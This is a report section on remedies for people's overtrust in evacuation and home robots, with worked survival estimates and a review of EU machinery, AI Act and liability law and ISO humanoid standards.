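A remedy for overtrust should make people less likely to follow a robot's wrong guidance but no less likely to follow its correct guidance. There is little evidence that any proposed remedy does this. Most of that evidence comes from experiments designed to answer other questions, and hardly any comes from a physical robot in an evacuation.

### When a warning does more harm than good

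A good evacuation robot saves lives only if people follow it, so a remedy for overtrust that makes people doubt every robot can lead to the deaths of some of the people it was meant to protect.

Suppose that 1,000 visitors each meet a guide robot in a fire, that the robot is right 95% of the time, and that 90% of people follow it. Those who follow it get out only if its directions are correct. Those who refuse take another exit, which is safe 80% of the time whether or not the robot is right. The table compares two warnings, one that lowers the share of people who follow the robot by 20 percentage points whether it is right or wrong, and one that lowers it only when the robot is wrong.

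| | Follow correct directions | Follow wrong directions | Get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 855 | 45 | 935 |
| Warning cuts all following | 665 | 35 | 905 |
| Warning cuts only wrong following | 855 | 35 | 943 |

Both warnings keep 10 people from following wrong directions, but the general warning also keeps 190 people from following correct ones. Compared with no warning, 30 fewer people get out with the general warning and eight more get out with the selective warning.

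If a general warning moves a share d of people from the robot to the other exit, the share who get out changes by

d(s − r),

where r is the chance that the robot is right and s the chance that the other exit is safe. The result is negative whenever the robot is better than the alternative. If the robot were right only 60% of the time, the same warning would save 40 more people in every 1,000. Whoever decides to warn the public about a guide robot therefore needs to know how reliable it is, and also how good the other exits are.

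Doubting a robot's correct advice does less harm when people have time to check it. Someone who distrusts what it says about paracetamol can phone a pharmacist and lose only a few minutes, so a general warning about doses could be worthwhile even if the robot is nearly always right. In a fire, a person who distrusts correct directions may not have time to correct the mistake.

### A robot that reports its own faults

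After the fire experiment, Robinette and colleagues recommended that a robot for dangerous situations clearly indicate when it is malfunctioning. In principle, this warning is selective because it appears only when the robot detects signs that it may be wrong.

An imperfect self-check can save lives if people act on its warnings. Suppose the robot in the example checks its directions before it points, and the check catches 60% of its errors but wrongly flags 2% of its correct directions. Out of 1,000 trips, it would flag 30 wrong directions and 19 correct ones. If a flag reduced the share of people who follow the robot from 90% to 20%, about 949 people would get out, 14 more than with no warning.

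The fire experiment gives little reason to expect that people will stop following a robot once they hear it is broken, because all five people who had heard this still followed theirs. But that robot was lit up and pointing again by the time they saw the smoke. A robot that detects a fault should probably switch off its sign, lower its arms and tell people which exit to use instead, though the experiment did not test this.

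A check cannot catch every kind of error. A robot with an outdated map may drive perfectly and detect no fault to report. People who learn that a robot announces its faults may also take its silence as a sign that its directions are right. In the example this would be reasonable, since only about 2% of the unflagged directions are wrong, but the 20 people who receive those wrong directions would have even less reason than before to look for another exit.

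General statements about a robot's limits are easier to provide but probably less effective. The robot in Holbrook's drone experiments told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs, yet they changed most of the identifications it disputed. Every group heard this caution, so the experiments cannot show whether people would have deferred even more without it.

### Stated uncertainty

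A robot could also say how sure it is each time it gives an instruction. In the trivia game described earlier, such wording changed behaviour a great deal, though only on a screen.

Whether the change helps depends on how well the robot's wording matches its accuracy. A manufacturer that feared lawsuits might have its robot hedge every instruction, which would amount to the general warning in the example above. People might also come to give constant hedging less weight, because players in the trivia game adjusted to how certain the model usually sounded.

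Steyvers and colleagues' results showed that even accurate hedges are of limited use to someone with no better way to decide. It would probably help more for the robot to say what it does not know. A robot that says "I was charging between two and five o'clock and did not see whether you took any tablets" tells its owner what to check, unlike one that says only "I'm fairly sure."

### Fewer human-like features

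People may expect a machine with a face and a friendly voice to have the judgment of a person. If so, removing those features should lower their expectations closer to what the machine can do.

The experiments suggest that making robots less humanlike would reduce overtrust only slightly. In Holbrook's drone experiments, a talking humanoid had little more influence than text from a machine without human features, and the guide robot that people followed in the fire experiment had wheels and no face. Conversation may matter more than appearance, because Misty's encouraging remarks raised people's trust. However, that study did not test whether people would follow bad advice.

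Some human-like features, such as the guide robot's arms, also make directions easier to understand. Removing a robot's arms or voice might reduce overtrust mainly by confusing people, who would then miss its correct directions too.

### Showing people failures during training

In the feeding-robot study, a video of a malfunction lowered trust only briefly and had no significant effect on how often people checked the robot. This study is the closest test over time of whether watching a robot fail helps people judge when to doubt it.

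One demonstration is therefore unlikely to be enough, and training would need repeating. It would also need to show the robot failing at the task people will rely on it for, such as by sending them towards a locked exit, because people may excuse a failure in a different task.

A trainer also has to decide how many failures to show. If a robot fails on 5% of trips, only 64% of trainees would see at least one failure in 20 ordinary trips (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64), and the rest might conclude that it never fails. Showing everyone two staged failures in five trips would suggest that the robot fails 40% of the time. The trainer can avoid both misunderstandings by staging failures and telling trainees how often the robot fails in ordinary use.

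Reducing overtrust carries a serious risk of making people trust a robot too little. In the forecasting research, people who saw a model make errors became less willing to use it, even though it outperformed a human. In the virtual office, a single detour made many people unwilling to follow the robot. If the robot had been a better guide than the exit sign, most of those people would have chosen the worse guide.

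Training also reaches only some of the people who need it. A company can train its staff, but a shopper or hotel guest may first meet the robot when the alarm sounds. Aroyo and colleagues call for education that helps users recognize undesirable trusting relationships with machines. They present this as future work and do not report that such education changes behaviour.

### Choosing before hearing the advice

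When people must make their own decision before getting the robot's advice, they have to think about the problem without its influence. If the robot's advice then differs from their decision, they at least notice the conflict.

Holbrook's drone operators always made their own identification before they heard the robot's, so choosing first evidently does not prevent people from deferring. It may still make them defer less often, but the experiments cannot measure this because no group heard the robot first. Participants who were confident in their first answer kept it more often, which suggests that the method works best for people who know something about the task. It would probably help a technician deciding whether to restart a machine she has inspected more than a visitor guessing which way to turn in an unfamiliar corridor.

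People in a fire don't have time for this method, but they could make the choice earlier. A robot that leads a visitor to a meeting room could stop at the nearest marked exit on the way and ask the visitor to work out the way back to it. Before giving any advice, a home robot could ask its owner how many tablets they have taken that day. This would take a few seconds and might also supply the information missing from the robot's record. Owners may find such questions tiresome and switch them off.

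### Monitoring the user's attention

A robot with cameras could estimate whether the person behind it is looking around or only at the robot. If the person has not noticed the exit sign, the robot could slow down or point it out. It could also try to recognize when it is talking to a child or someone who seems confused, and call an adult before giving an instruction.

This remedy addresses a weakness seen in the fire experiment, where few people noticed the exit sign. But none of the experiments described above tested whether people are less likely to follow a robot's wrong guidance if the robot monitors their attention.

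Attention is also an imperfect guide to trust. People may stare at a robot because they are suspicious of it, or look at an exit sign and still follow the robot. Smoke would make faces hard to see just when the information mattered most. A home robot would have to watch its owners constantly, so they would lose privacy every day in return for help in a rare emergency. A faulty robot would also be using the same cameras to choose the route and to estimate the person's state of mind, so one camera failure could make both wrong.

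### Signs and alarms that can contradict the robot

An exit sign, a carbon monoxide alarm or a padlock on a power switch can warn people about a robot's error even if the robot does not detect it. This seems to work on screen, because most people who did not follow the robot in the 2015 virtual office took the marked exit nearby. But a sign helps only people who notice it, so it has to be conspicuous as well as correct.

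A sign can also contradict a robot that is right. Suppose that exactly one of two exits is safe, that the robot is right 95% of the time and the sign 80% of the time, and that their errors are independent. In 1,000 emergencies, the sign would be right and the robot wrong 40 times, while the robot would be right and the sign wrong 190 times. If the sign were right 99% of the time, those figures would be about 50 and 10. A sign that can change when a corridor is blocked is therefore a much better safeguard than a fixed one.

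The signs must also get their information from a different source than the robot does. If a building's control system sends the same staircase data to the robot and the signs, one faulty sensor can cause both to direct people to a dangerous route, and the matching directions would make people more confident in it.

When the robot and the signs disagree, people may also lose time by stopping in a smoky corridor to decide which to believe. Staff could set a simple rule in advance, such as always following the signs when the robot points elsewhere. This rule is sound only if the signs are more reliable than the robot.

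Such safeguards are easier to justify at home and at work. A carbon monoxide alarm that sounds only when the air is unsafe does not lead people to ignore a robot's correct advice, and checking for a padlock delays a restart by only a minute or two.

### Robots that only keep out of the way

Designers could avoid overtrust in a robot's guidance by giving robots no guiding role in an emergency. Zhou, Hunt and Bode (2026) argue for this in *Beyond Collision Avoidance*, citing legal liability, ethical concerns and the risk that people will follow a malfunctioning robot into danger. A delivery or cleaning robot would then only have to let people past. Robots usually stop by default when they meet a crowd, but several stopped robots can block a narrow corridor.

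The researchers tested other ways of making room with 56 people aged 18 to 34, whom they recruited at two universities in Bristol. Participants played a first-person game in which a fire alarm sounded and they had to leave a virtual hotel through a corridor 2.2 metres wide and 30 metres long. Four robots were in the corridor. For half of the participants, the walls had niches just large enough for a robot. Each person experienced four behaviours and ranked them from 1 (best) to 4:

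- the robots moved aside, into the niches if there were any (average rank 1.29);
- they travelled along the walls in the same direction as the person (2.25);
- they stopped where they were (2.91);
- they took the shortest route out, down the middle of the corridor (3.55).

Niches roughly doubled the closest distance between participants and robots that moved aside, from 0.81 to 1.66 metres, and participants also reported feeling calmer.

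When the robots travelled along the walls and ignored the niches, participants felt more delayed than those in the plain corridor, although the two groups' recorded movements did not differ significantly. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people expect a capable robot to use an obvious space and are bothered when it doesn't, but they did not measure expectations directly. The effect was also small (r = 0.15, where the maximum is 1), so they overstate it when they call the increase in perceived delay drastic.

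The experiment is reasonable evidence that people prefer a robot that moves aside to one that freezes. None of the robots guided anyone, so it does not show that moving aside is safer than guiding. Participants could also practise in the hotel as long as they liked before the alarm, so they already knew the way out. The researchers accept that guidance can help disoriented people, and those people would lose the most if robots only moved aside.

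In the example at the start of this section, withdrawing the robot would send all 1,000 visitors to the other exit, and 800 would get out instead of 935. If the robot were right only 60% of the time, 620 people would get out with it and 800 without it. A ban on guiding is therefore sensible for robots whose reliability nobody has established, but fewer people would get out if it also applied to a robot that has proved better than the signs.

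Robots that give way to people may also guide them by accident. A robot moving along the wall towards an exit could appear to be leading the way, and a visitor who has followed a robot around a shop all afternoon might follow it into its niche. The Bristol experiment could not detect this effect because all the participants were already heading for an exit they knew.

### The EU's Machinery Regulation and AI Act

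As of late 2026, European law deals more clearly with how a robot moves than with the instructions it gives people. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets health and safety requirements for the design of machines. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive, according to *Regulation on machinery* (2026), a guide from the Italian technical publisher Certifico. Some documents still give the original date of 14 January, which an official correction changed.

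Besides the physical dangers of machines, the regulation covers how some of them communicate. Where relevant, machines that act with some autonomy and whose behaviour can evolve must respond to people appropriately, for example in words, gestures or facial expressions. They must also explain their planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, such as "what it is going to do and why", as quoted by Certifico. This covers a humanoid announcing that it is about to lift a box, but does not clearly cover one telling someone how many tablets to take, because taking them is the person's action and not the robot's. The requirement also gives manufacturers a reason to add expressive features, which conflicts with the proposal to make robots less human-like.

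The regulation may not cover some robots. It excludes equipment made specifically for amusement parks, as well as household appliances that certain electrical and radio rules already cover. It is unclear whether a home humanoid counts as a household appliance.

The EU's AI Act is the law that mentions overtrust most directly, as "automation bias". Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Providers must enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on a system's output. The text reproduced by activeMind.legal specifically mentions systems that give information or recommendations for people's decisions. In principle, this covers harm from what a robot tells someone.

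The protection covers only the people whom an organization assigns to oversee the system, such as a security officer who supervises guide robots, and not the visitor who follows one. It also requires only awareness, which may not change what people do. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In the fire experiment, those causes could have included the robot's label and the smoky way back, and a warning to a supervisor would not change either of them.

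The duty is also not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emotion recognition and could therefore affect a robot that reads people's faces for fear;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

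The amendment also means that Article 14 will no longer apply directly to AI in machines. The European Commission must write the relevant requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation from a French organization that follows workplace risks in Europe, notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Until the Commission does so, it is unclear how strongly the rules for humanoids will address automation bias.

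It will also matter whether the AI is classified as a safety component. Under the amended Act, AI used only for user assistance unrelated to safety is not a safety component, but AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is. Software that chooses an evacuation route seems to count as one, because its purpose is to prevent harm. A home robot's conversational model is harder to classify. Its manufacturer could call it a convenience, while an injured owner could point out that a wrong answer about gas endangered the household. A safety component is high-risk only if it also meets the Act's other conditions, including one about independent assessment of the product.

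The amendment also softened the general duty to teach staff about AI. Companies must take measures to support their employees' understanding, but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A company could meet this duty with training that makes its staff no less likely to follow a faulty robot.

### Product liability

Liability law decides who pays after an injury. In 2021, Aroyo and colleagues listed it among the tools that needed study if the risks of overtrust were to fall on the right parties. The EU has since replaced its Product Liability Directive with Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which treats software as a product and was due to cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that a defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

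These rules fit the case of a humanoid that falls on someone because of a software fault. They fit wrong instructions less easily, because the directive's preamble does not count information as a product. Under the older directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a newspaper was not a defective product just because a health article in it told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes.

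A robot differs from a newspaper because its own software produces the advice. An owner who took too much paracetamol on its advice could argue that the software was defective, and the manufacturer could reply that the complaint was really about information. How courts will decide is uncertain. The owner would also have to prove what the robot said, which may be difficult if only the manufacturer has a recording.

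### Standards for humanoids

Engineers use technical standards to show that a machine is reasonably safe. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is preparing one, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively balance, including humanoids. By June 2026, it had reached the committee draft stage, when experts review and comment on a text that can still change. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, dates the start of the work to July 2025 and describes a three-year timeline, which would put publication in about mid-2028.

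The group began the work because a robot that needs power to stay upright can fall when someone switches it off, a hazard that existing industrial standards did not address. The scope covers all significant hazards of such robots in normal use and foreseeable misuse. It does not mention spoken instructions or people's trust in them, so it seems to be mainly about harm from movement.

The draft also applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It could cover a humanoid in a warehouse, but not one that guides visitors around a shop or reminds someone at home to take medicine. For household robots, ISO points to other standards such as ISO 13482. A second part of the new standard will cover how companies install and use these robots in particular workplaces. A rule about a robot telling an operator that a machine is safe to restart could belong there.
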